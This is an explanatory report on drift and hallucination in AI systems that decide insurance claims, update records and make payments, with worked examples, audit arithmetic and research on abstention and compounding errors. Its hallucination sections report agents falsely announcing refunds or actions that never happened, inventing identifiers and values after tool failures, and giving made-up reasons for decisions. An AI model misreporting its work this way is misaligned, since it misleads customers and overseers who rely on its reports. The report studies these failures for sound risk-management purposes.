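# Model drift and hallucination in automated decisions on records and payments

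## What model drift and hallucination are, and how they differ from ordinary software faults

Insurers, banks and public agencies use software to decide claims, approve payments and change the records they keep about people. Older programs follow rules that people wrote. Newer ones often contain a predictive model, which has learned patterns from past cases, or a language model, which is trained to predict text and can be used to read documents, fill in fields, give reasons or choose actions. These models can fail in two ways that ordinary software rarely does. Model drift is a change over time in how well, or in what way, a deployed model performs. Hallucination is output stated as fact that has no basis in the source documents or in reality. Both tend to be silent failures, meaning the wrong output is well formed and raises no technical error, so the case moves on to the next step.

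Older software follows written rules, whereas a predictive model gets its logic from historic data. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines an algorithm for insurers as "a set of rules that, if followed, will give a prescribed result". A programmer can point to the line of rule-based software that produced a wrong payment, but a predictive model often has no such line. The US supervisory definition of a "model" likewise excludes rule-based software.

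### One claim, from invoice to letter

Suppose a pipe bursts and a policyholder sends the insurer a claim form and a plumber's invoice for $1,840. The policy covers the damage and has a $500 deductible, the part of the cost that the customer bears, so the correct payment is $1,340. (A benefit claim goes through much the same steps, including the veterans' benefits claims whose automation official auditors have examined.)

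A person or a program has to read the plumber's invoice. A rule-based program extracts the characters from a fixed place on the page, so it gets nothing useful if the plumber uses a different layout. A predictive model returns the most probable character for each printed mark, so it may read a smudged 1 as a 7. A language model that accepts images processes the whole page and infers the values from layout and wording together. According to *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026), a cheque-reading study by staff of the bank BNY, the attraction is that the firm no longer has to maintain templates and checks for every format.

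The values then go into fields for the policy number, the date of loss, the amount and so on. A rule copies whatever number follows the word "Total". A predictive model scores each number on the page for how likely it is to be the total and picks the one with the highest score. For a language model, the firm supplies a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each one takes. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model is told to extract only the requested fields and leave a missing one empty. But the schema constrains only the form of the answer, so if the invoice has no date, an invented one can still pass the type check.

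At the decision step, an explicit rule sets the conditions for payment. For example, if the policy was in force on the date of loss and the cause is on the list of covered causes, the system pays the invoice less the deductible. A predictive model produces a number, such as a 4% probability of fraud, and a rule with a threshold turns that number into an action. A language model can take the policy wording and the plumber's notes as input and return "pay" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons.

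Approving a claim changes the system of record, the database that the insurer treats as the authoritative account of the claim. Rule-based code writes the status and amount in a fixed sequence and halts if the database returns an error. A predictive model is of little use here, except perhaps to match the claim to the right customer when two are called J. Martin. A language model can update the database itself if the insurer runs it as an agent, which carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a database or a payment interface. The agent selects the record, composes the new values and processes the database's reply. Payment works the same way. Code copies $1,340 and the bank details from the record and blocks anything over a set limit, a predictive model scores the transfer for fraud, and an agent fills in the payee and amount and submits them.

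The remaining task is to write the letter to the claimant. A rule selects a standard paragraph by reason code. A predictive model cannot write, but a technique called SHAP computes how much each fact about the case raised or lowered the model's score, and a language model can turn those numbers into prose. The letter matters most when a claim is denied, because it may be the only explanation the claimant can use in an appeal.

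### Drift, and variation that is not drift

A little notation helps to keep the kinds of change apart. Write x for a case as the system receives it, Y for the correct answer and f for the model. Then

error rate = Σₓ P(x) · P(f(x) ≠ Y | x)

The model's overall error rate is the sum, across all types of case, of how often each type arrives multiplied by how often the model gets it wrong. The rate can change because the cases, the correct answers, or the model itself changes.

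Data drift is a change in the distribution of cases, P(x), from the one the model was built or tested on. Suppose the invoice reader gets 2% of scanned invoices wrong and 10% of photographed ones. If a tenth of invoices are photographs, the overall error rate is 2.8%. If the insurer then launches an app and photographs rise to half of all invoices, the overall rate rises to 6%, even though the model's error rate for each kind of image hasn't changed.

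Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same kind of case. For example, if the insurer changes its policies in July to exclude slow leaks, a model trained on last year's decisions will keep approving those claims. Or fraudsters may start attaching genuine plumbers' invoices, so that such an invoice no longer indicates an honest claim. The insurer may be slow to find out because of label delay, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was correct, for example through an appeal or a chargeback.

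Version drift occurs when somebody, often an outside provider, alters the model or the system serving it, often without changing its name. For example, a model that used to return the date 03/04/2026 on a claim form as 4 March may start returning it as 3 April, making a valid policy look as if it had lapsed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, contrast this with ordinary software libraries, where a change comes with a new version number and the user tests it before choosing to adopt it. Providers of hosted language models change weights, safety policies and serving equipment without changing the address customers use. Firms usually detect such changes by repeatedly running a fixed set of cases with known answers through the system.

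Run-to-run variation can look like drift, but it occurs even when the model hasn't changed over time. The same model can return different outputs for the same input because it chooses its words partly at random. For example, an adjuster who submits the same notes twice might get "covered" and then "refer to a specialist". This variation is hard to distinguish from version drift. Chishti and colleagues had a model write a database function that passed all their tests, and the next day its code failed one of them. They suspected a silent update, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and acknowledge that normal randomness can also change the output.

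Some definitions of drift are narrower. A bulletin from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance defines model drift as a decay in performance caused by differences between the training data and the data in use. This covers data drift and can fairly be read to cover concept drift. It does not cover a provider replacing the model, which the bulletin can address only through its separate provisions on third-party systems.

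### Three forms of hallucination

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, defines them as output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the context supplied. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify them, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, though many separate errors about the world from departures from the given documents. If a claim form leaves the postcode blank and the model fills in the right one from memory, the output is unfaithful to the form but true. It is therefore not a hallucination under the stricter definition, which covers only output that neither the documents nor the facts support, but an auditor would still want to know where the postcode came from. For automated decisions, it is more useful to ask what the false statement is about.

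A wrong value in a field may be a hallucination or a misreading. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of document reading, has a case where a model returns a tax of 4.32 for a printed 2.32, which is a misreading, and another where it returns an address that appears nowhere on the page, which is a hallucination. Cheques show why hallucinated values are hard to catch. A cheque carries its amount in both numerals and words, and a mismatch is a warning of fraud or error. Choi and colleagues gave two models, both since superseded, 124 cheques on which the two amounts differed. GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for 9.7% of them and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 4.0%. A program that compares the two fields will find nothing wrong with those cheques. The obvious explanation is that the models copied one field into the other, though matching outputs don't prove this in any single case. When the researchers blacked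 out the numerals but left the words visible, the shares rose to 71.0% and 52.4%.

When a value is missing, an automated system should often abstain and pass the case to a person. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance and forced it to call a lookup tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.1% of 688 trials, the model presented a value without warning or gave a false reason for not answering. The rate was zero when the tool's reply carried an error status, and 45.3% when the status was "ok" and the text "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. These figures include answers that repeated the unusable text as if it were the balance, so they overstate how often the model made up a plausible number.

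An invented reason is a false account of why a decision was made. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained predictive models on four public datasets, took 100 adverse decisions from each, such as refusals of credit, and used SHAP to find the three facts that most influenced each decision. Five language models then wrote explanations. The most common error was to present a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. The smaller models did this with 51–59% of the favourable facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Some explanations included reasons that had no basis. For example, an explanation for a student who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

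A true reason can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whom exact rules bar from public housing on two separate grounds, assets above $100,000 and ownership of a suitable home. The language model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would reapply and be refused again. This is an omission rather than a hallucination, and checking whether the stated reason is correct would not catch it.

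However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the reasons language models give for their own choices help, on average, to predict what the models will do in other cases. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were highly misleading, meaning that every model that used them to make a prediction got the answer wrong. The two results are broadly compatible, because explaining its own choice is a different task for a model from explaining a score that another system produced.

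The remaining form is a false report that an action was done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failures ended with the agent falsely announcing success. This happened in roughly one conversation in ten. In telecom tasks the figure was 3% of failures, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, though Advani examined only one such setting. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an agent that invented return identifiers for an Amazon order after the interface had rejected its requests. Outside the laboratory, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classes 679 user reports, about a tenth of those it sorted, as accounts of agents misstating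 what they had done.

Whether this last form counts as hallucination depends on how the term is defined. *Agent-Diff* (2026) includes it, in categories separate from invented parameter values. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as distinct from hallucination because the agent's own tool records already contain the evidence against the claim. An insurer can therefore detect the false claim from the tool-call logs alone, without going back to the invoice.

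### The comparison with rule faults

A rule fault is an error in explicitly programmed logic. It makes the system mishandle every matching case in the same way until someone corrects the code.

| | Rule fault | Data or concept drift | Version drift | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm reproduce it? | Yes, with the same input | Yes, if it kept the model and the cases | Often not, once the old version is gone | Sometimes; a second run may be correct |
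| Does it raise an error? | Sometimes | No | Only if it breaks the output format | Rarely |
| Does it hit all similar cases? | Yes | All those that the change affects, to varying degrees | Unevenly; some tasks may improve | Usually not |
| Can the firm trace it to a code change? | Usually | No, the code is the same | Perhaps to the provider's change, if disclosed | Usually not |
| Does a test passed before release still hold later? | Yes, for the same code and requirements | It holds for the old cases and says little about new ones | No | Only as a rate, not for a single output |

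Ordinary software faults can resemble drift and hallucination. They are often silent. For example, code that omits the deductible pays $1,840, a valid amount, on every claim like this one. They can also be intermittent, as when two programs update the same claim at the same moment and one overwrites the other. A rule can even become outdated without any change to the code, because the policy wording has changed.

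A firm that runs its own copy of a model, with the same weights, software and settings throughout, has no version drift and can remove most run-to-run variation. The main setting is the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output; Van den Bulck and colleagues set it to zero. Data drift and concept drift remain because the world keeps changing. Hallucination also remains, and it can be as regular as a fault in a rule. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' employment data, one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

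Ordinary software faults can also lead a model to hallucinate. For example, a lookup tool may return "ok" when it has found nothing. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, this fault affected how often the model fabricated an answer much more than the subject of the question did.

### Records, payments and operational risk

A wrong answer on a screen does harm if somebody acts on it, but once it is in a system of record, other programs act on it by default. Suppose the model invents an earlier water-damage claim for the policyholder with the burst pipe. The renewal program raises the premium, the fraud model counts the claim as a warning sign, and next year's training data include it. Nothing distinguishes the invented entry from one that a clerk checked, and correcting it later does not correct the copies. Reconciliation can reveal such errors. It means comparing one set of records with an independent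 one, such as a ledger with bank statements, and explaining every difference. Comparing a database with a second one filled from it will not reveal the error, because both contain the same entry.

Mistaken payments are hard to recover. An insurer that sends $13,400 instead of $1,340 has to ask for the difference back, and the recipient may have spent it or disappeared. A wrongful refusal is less visible, because the insurer keeps the money and the claimant has to notice the error and appeal. A false report that a payment has gone out is even less visible, because it gives the customer a reason to stop asking.

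Bank supervisors call losses of this sort operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standard for bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed "internal processes, people and systems" or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. Drift and hallucination need no new category, because the committee's list of loss events already includes "Model / system misoperation", data entry errors, incorrect client records and outsourcing.

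The standard applies to banks, not to the insurer in the example, but it shows what any count of losses leaves out. It counts incorrect client records only if they caused a loss, and the capital calculation uses losses net of recoveries. Mistaken payments that the bank recovers in full therefore add nothing to the net figure, however many customers received them. A customer wrongly refused money is counted only if the bank later has to pay for the mistake.

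## What theory says about detecting drift and about how errors spread

An insurer that automates its claims wants to know how soon it can detect that the system has got worse, and how far one wrong output can spread before somebody stops it. Theory can answer much of both questions before any experiment, and most of the mathematics is short. But the answers rest on questionable assumptions, mainly that errors are independent of each other and that a model's confidence score is accurate.

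### Why watching the inputs cannot reveal concept drift

With x again standing for a claim as the system receives it and y for the correct decision, the joint distribution of the two splits into

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Data drift changes P(x), the mix of claims that arrive, and concept drift changes P(y | x), the correct decision for each kind of claim. The literature also calls them "virtual drift" and "real drift", respectively (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, their survey of detection methods, proves that drift amounts to a statistical dependence between the data and time. With data drift, the date of a claim helps to predict its contents. With concept drift, the date helps to predict the correct decision even for someone who already knows x.

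Suppose the insurer monitors only the model's inputs and outputs, such as the average invoice, the share of photographs, the model's decisions and its confidence scores. If the model hasn't changed, these depend only on x and on randomness whose distribution doesn't change over time. So if P(x) is the same in August as in June, each of these quantities also has the same distribution in both months. An alarm built on them is then exactly as likely to go off as it would be without drift, so its chance of detecting the drift equals its false-alarm rate, even with more data or better statistical methods.

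When an insurer stops covering slow leaks in July, only the correct decision on those claims changes. Pipes still leak at the same rate, customers send in the same forms, and the model approves the same share of claims with the same confidence.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit. Without correct answers, a monitor can detect a change in the inputs, or in the inputs and the answers together, but not in the answers alone. It can therefore pick up some new kinds of fraud, because fraudsters who adopt a new trick often change their paperwork too. But the alarm shows only that the paperwork has changed. It could also go off because the insurer has started selling in another state, where the model works just as well.

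The insurer can partly avoid the impossibility result, because what counts as concept drift depends on what the insurer puts into x. If x included the version of the policy in force, the July exclusion would show up as a new value in x, and P(y | x) would not have changed. The insurer can also tell the people who run the model that the policy has changed, which takes less work than any statistical test. The result matters most for changes that nobody announces, such as a new kind of fraud.

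The insurer needs correct answers to detect real drift. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) observes that methods for handling real drift typically rely on feedback about the model's performance, while methods for virtual drift can work without it. In claims handling, this feedback is late and lopsided because appeals take some months to reveal wrongful refusals, and few people report being overpaid.

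Even when the error rate is known, it may not reveal drift. Hinder and colleagues warn that a model's losses are only loosely connected to real drift. For example, a model's overall error rate could stay at 2% while it gets worse at leaks and better at storm damage.

Version drift is in principle easier to detect, because the insurer can rerun its fixed test set without waiting for an appeal. But the test set contains the answers that were correct when it was written, so after July it will still score the approval of a slow leak as correct until somebody updates the answers.

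### How long an audit takes to notice

Random audits avoid label delay because staff take a random sample of decided claims and work out the correct answers straight away, instead of waiting for complaints. The question is how many claims they have to check.

Suppose the insurer handles 50,000 claims a month with an average payment of $400, and the share of wrong payments rises from 1% to 2%. That adds 500 wrong payments a month, or $200,000 if the wrong payments are of average size and the claimants were owed nothing. The standard sample-size formula for noticing such a rise is

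n = [(1.645 · √(0.01 · 0.99) + 0.842 · √(0.02 · 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when the true rate is still 1%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate has reached 2%. So the insurer needs to audit about 800 decisions. At the 1% rate, it would expect 8 wrong payments among them, and it could raise the alarm at 13. This rule gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and catches the doubling about 81% of the time.

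At 200 audits a month, 800 audits take four months. By then the insurer has made 2,000 extra wrong payments, worth $800,000, and still has a one-in-five chance of having missed the change. A single month's audits are nearly useless for detecting it. The auditors would expect two errors a month before the change and four after it, but even when the error rate hasn't changed, they would find four or more in about one month in seven.

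The formula does not include the number of claims, so an insurer needs about 800 audits whether it handles five million claims a month or 5,000, though the burden is much heavier for the smaller insurer. Smaller rises are far harder to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would cost $100,000 a month, and detecting it takes about 2,800 audits, or fourteen months at the same pace.

These figures are optimistic in assuming that the insurer knows its old error rate exactly, that the auditors are always right, and that all 800 decisions date from after the change. If the insurer has only an estimate of the old rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,800 audits from each period. Alarm algorithms can save some time by giving recent cases more weight, but the difference between two errors and four is little evidence for any algorithm.

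The arithmetic does support auditing faster. Even at $60 an audit, 800 audits cost $48,000, less than a quarter of what one month of the higher error rate costs in wrong payments. An insurer that spreads the audits over four months to save on staff loses more in wrong payments than it saves.

### Why language models guess

An audit can show that wrong payments have doubled, but not why a language model fills in a missing invoice date instead of leaving the field empty. The best-known theoretical account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. It has one part for each stage of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection, and post-training, in which the developer adjusts the model to be useful and truthful.

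The first part links writing valid text to recognising it. Take the set of all plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, V, and erroneous ones, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit this test. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as the answer "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

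generation error rate ≥ 2 · (test error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off. A calibrated model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

The proof handles the two kinds of test mistake separately. The first is giving an erroneous text a probability above 1/|E|. This adds 1/(2|E|) to the test's error rate, because errors make up half the items and are equally likely. The model generates that text at least twice as often, with a probability above 1/|E|. The second mistake is giving a valid text too little probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability texts the same total probability as the training data do. If few of the possible texts are valid, the valid ones can account for only a little of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

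The bound can be very tight, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date in the test. It is right about all the errors but wrong about the one valid date, which counts for half the test, so its test error rate is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model will name a wrong date 364 times out of 365 on average, which is also about 99.7%.

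Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) found an earlier version of this rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for models that receive no prompt and cannot answer "I don't know".

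In a claim, an invoice date that the plumber forgot to write is an arbitrary fact in the same sense, because nothing else on the page determines it. If the date is printed clearly, a competent model can learn to tell the right date from a wrong one, so its test error rate is low and the bound is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about blank fields, illegible fields and failed lookups, but very little reason to worry about clean fields.

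The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise returns "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Since post-training can move a model away from calibration, something else has to explain why models still guess afterward.

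Their explanation is that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

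A firm can create the same incentive without meaning to. If an insurer chooses between suppliers by the share of claims each system settles correctly, and counts a referral to staff as a failure, it will tend to buy a system that guesses when it is unsure.

The theory has weak points. It gives only a minimum error rate, so a high error rate on well-documented facts does not contradict it. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though publications cite these repeatedly and few references should therefore appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that represent such facts poorly. That may well be right, but the theory can then accommodate almost any pattern of errors after the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the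 reward for guessing as causes without separating them empirically. The difference would matter to an insurer, because better grading can fix only the reward for guessing.

### When to pay and when to refer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. With a probability p of being correct, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if

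p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of L = t/(1 − t) makes a chosen confidence t the break-even point, because it solves L/(1 + L) = t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% needs 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from a firm's documents, uses a penalty of 4, so answering makes sense only at 80% confidence or above. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the idea of answering only above a confidence threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case.

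For payments, the insurer can calculate the penalty from its accounts. Suppose a human review costs $6 and a wrong payment loses $200 on average, after any recoveries. If q is the chance that a payment is wrong, paying it automatically loses $200q on average. The insurer should therefore pay automatically only if 200q < 6, so q must be below 3%.

This is the same rule as before with t = 97%. A correct automatic payment saves the $6, and a wrong one saves the $6 but loses $200, a net loss of $194. The ratios 194/6 and 0.97/0.03 are both about 32.

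The 3% cut-off holds only if the reviewer catches every error and every claim puts the same amount at risk. If reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, a review prevents only $150 of the expected $200 loss, and the cut-off rises to 4%. The amount at risk also varies. The payment for the burst pipe in the earlier example is $1,340, so if the insurer could recover half of a mistaken payment, the cut-off for that claim would fall to 0.9%. With a single threshold for all claims, the insurer would therefore review too many small payments and too few large ones.

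A more serious omission is the claimant's loss. The $200 is what the insurer loses by paying too much, and a wrongful refusal costs the insurer nothing unless somebody appeals. An insurer that applied the rule to refusals and counted only its own costs would automatically refuse far too many claims. The formula can account for the claimant's loss, but only if somebody decides to include it.

Under this rule, the insurer whose wrong payments doubled from 1% to 2% should keep paying automatically while it repairs the model if the errors are spread evenly, because every claim is still below the 3% cut-off. Reviewing all 50,000 claims would cost $300,000 a month and prevent only $200,000 in losses. But if the 500 extra errors are all among 1,000 slow-leak claims, reviewing just those claims costs $6,000 and prevents $100,000 in losses. The insurer therefore gains far more from knowing which claims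 contain the errors than from knowing the total number of errors, and it relies on the confidence score to find those claims.

### When the confidence score is wrong

To apply the rule, the insurer needs q for each claim, but it has only a score. Calibration, the usual test of a score, is not enough. If 2% of payments are wrong, a score that gives every claim a 2% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the insurer choose which claims to review.

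In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the term "discrimination" for the missing ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

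Those studies mostly asked models to recall facts without looking anything up, which is harder than reading an invoice, and an insurer would start from a much lower error rate than 25%. The percentages will not apply to the insurer, but a similar trade-off should. When the score is poor at separating correct claims from wrong ones, the insurer has to send a great many correct claims to staff to catch the wrong ones.

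An alternative to using the score is to tell the model the threshold. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models seem to respond more to the wording of an instruction than to the threshold it sets. Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. An insurer that saw 91% of doubtful claims referred to staff might wrongly conclude that the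 model was applying the insurer's risk policy rather than responding to the added line.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes something similar in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With one prompt, the model abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers also tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. Training may work better than prompting. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to adjust its abstentions to a stated target, though it notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

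The safer design keeps the threshold outside the model, where ordinary code compares the model's score with 3%. Raising the required confidence can then never increase the number of automatic payments, which was not guaranteed with Moon's models. But someone has to calibrate the score on cases with known answers, and the calibration may not transfer to other cases. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than the simple instruction to abstain. An insurer would therefore need to calibrate on its own audited claims and recalibrate when the mix of claims changes.

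Even a well-calibrated score becomes unreliable under concept drift. The score depends only on x, so it stays the same when the correct answer changes but the claims do not. After July, the model will approve slow leaks with 99% confidence, the code will calculate a 1% chance of error, and the payments will go out. The abstention rule applies only when the model's confidence is low, so only the audits will catch these errors.

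### How errors compound over many steps

So far each claim has involved a single decision. But an agent that reads the invoice, finds the customer, checks the policy, updates the record and sends the payment may take 20 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For only 1% of claims to fail, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

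In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s. With a success rate of p per step, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). The chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer run. They note that the formula assumes the success rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself.

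The 82% figure, which assumes that steps fail independently, is already close to the worst case. Suppose each step fails in 1% of claims. If no two failures ever fall on the same claim, 80% of claims go through without a fault, which is the lowest possible share. If the failures all fall on the same claims, because a few invoices cause errors at every step, the share rises to 99%, which is the highest possible.

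It is dangerous to assume that the rate stays at 99%, because a developer usually measures a step by giving it correct input, while in operation each step receives whatever the previous one produced. If the agent picks the wrong J. Martin at step three, it can carry out the remaining seventeen steps perfectly and still check the wrong person's policy, update the wrong person's record and pay into the wrong person's account. A reviewer who graded each step by whether it followed from the one before would give this run 19 out of 20. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this pattern in agents generally, where later steps reuse a wrong identifier or a missing filter as if it were correct, and the result is consistent but wrong.

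Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time. They planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was a hundred turns later, and this happened with larger models too. However, versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason in this way, so this effect is probably weaker now. Reasoning does not help with the wrong J. Martin, though, because nothing in the later steps looks wrong.

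Errors spread from one claim to another through the system of record. Suppose that three later decisions read a wrong entry before anyone corrects it, and that each has a 20% chance of producing another wrong entry. Each error then creates 0.6 new ones on average, those create 0.36, and the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 wrong entries, including the original. If ten decisions read the entry, each error creates two more on average, and the number of new errors doubles with each round until somebody intervenes. With the same 20% chance, whether errors die out depends on how many programs read the record and how long the correction takes. Label delay therefore both hides the drift and gives each wrong entry more time to be copied.

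Recovery reduces the effect of compounding errors. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they matter, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of a correct result over 20 steps rises from 82% to 90%. If it repairs nine in ten, that chance rises to 98%. This is the strongest objection to the pessimistic version of the compounding argument, and it is a good one wherever the agent gets a clear signal that something went wrong, such as an error message from the database.

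*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, and can make it worse. In one comparison of three models that the survey cites, the strongest was right 94% of the time at first and corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the weakest was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8%. The strongest model still ended up with far fewer errors. How often a model detected its errors did not predict how often it corrected them.

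At a correction rate of 16.7%, the 82% rises only to 85%. If the model's second look also spoils one correct step in 500, the whole gain disappears. Those models are old and the questions were reasoning problems, so the figures are weak evidence about a current agent handling claims. They do show why a designer should not assume a high correction rate just because the model will check its own work. The agent also has to catch an error in time, because discovering the wrong J. Martin after the money has left does not undo the payment.

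### Two checkers are not twice as good

A common response is to add a second checker. If each of two checkers misses 10% of errors, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general both miss p², but only if they fail independently. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7%, almost four times as much. At a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing.

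Even checkers that don't influence each other will tend to miss the same errors if some errors are hard for both. Suppose 90% of errors are easy and each checker misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 82% of them. Each checker misses 10% of errors overall, but 6.8% get past both, nearly all of them hard. Adding a third similar checker only reduces this to 5.5%, whereas three independent checkers would miss 0.1%. Of 500 extra wrong payments a month, the two checkers would let 34 through, compared with 5 if they were independent.

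Such hard cases are likely when the checkers are language models. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps of other agents, reports that one of the models' most common failings is overlooking factual errors that are small or buried in long texts. A single wrong digit in a bank account number is an error of this kind.

Asking the same model twice removes some wrong answers but leaves others. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and withhold its answer if the two replies disagreed. Their scores imply that wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. With Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds of the wrong answers remained. Random guesses among many possible answers would rarely have matched, so either many of the errors must have been mistakes the model makes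 consistently, or the model, which also judged whether its replies agreed, was too lenient. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly lengthened the runs their models could complete.

How strongly the errors of different models correlate has to be measured, but the formula already shows that a second checker is more useful when its errors correlate less with the first's. A different model reading the same database entry shares the entry's errors, however good the model is. A mediocre check against a separate source, such as the bank's own statement or a phone call to the plumber, may catch more because its errors have separate causes. Concept drift is the extreme case of shared error, since models trained on last year's decisions will all approve a slow leak in August.

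## Experiments that give a model the same task many times

An insurer can directly measure how much a model's answers vary between runs by sending it the same claim a hundred times and counting the different answers. This test does not require audits or appeals because it does not compare the answers with a correct one, so it also cannot show whether the model is right.

### Why identical requests give different outputs

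A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. With the temperature set to zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should always produce the same text. In practice, hosted models often produce different text when given the same request again.

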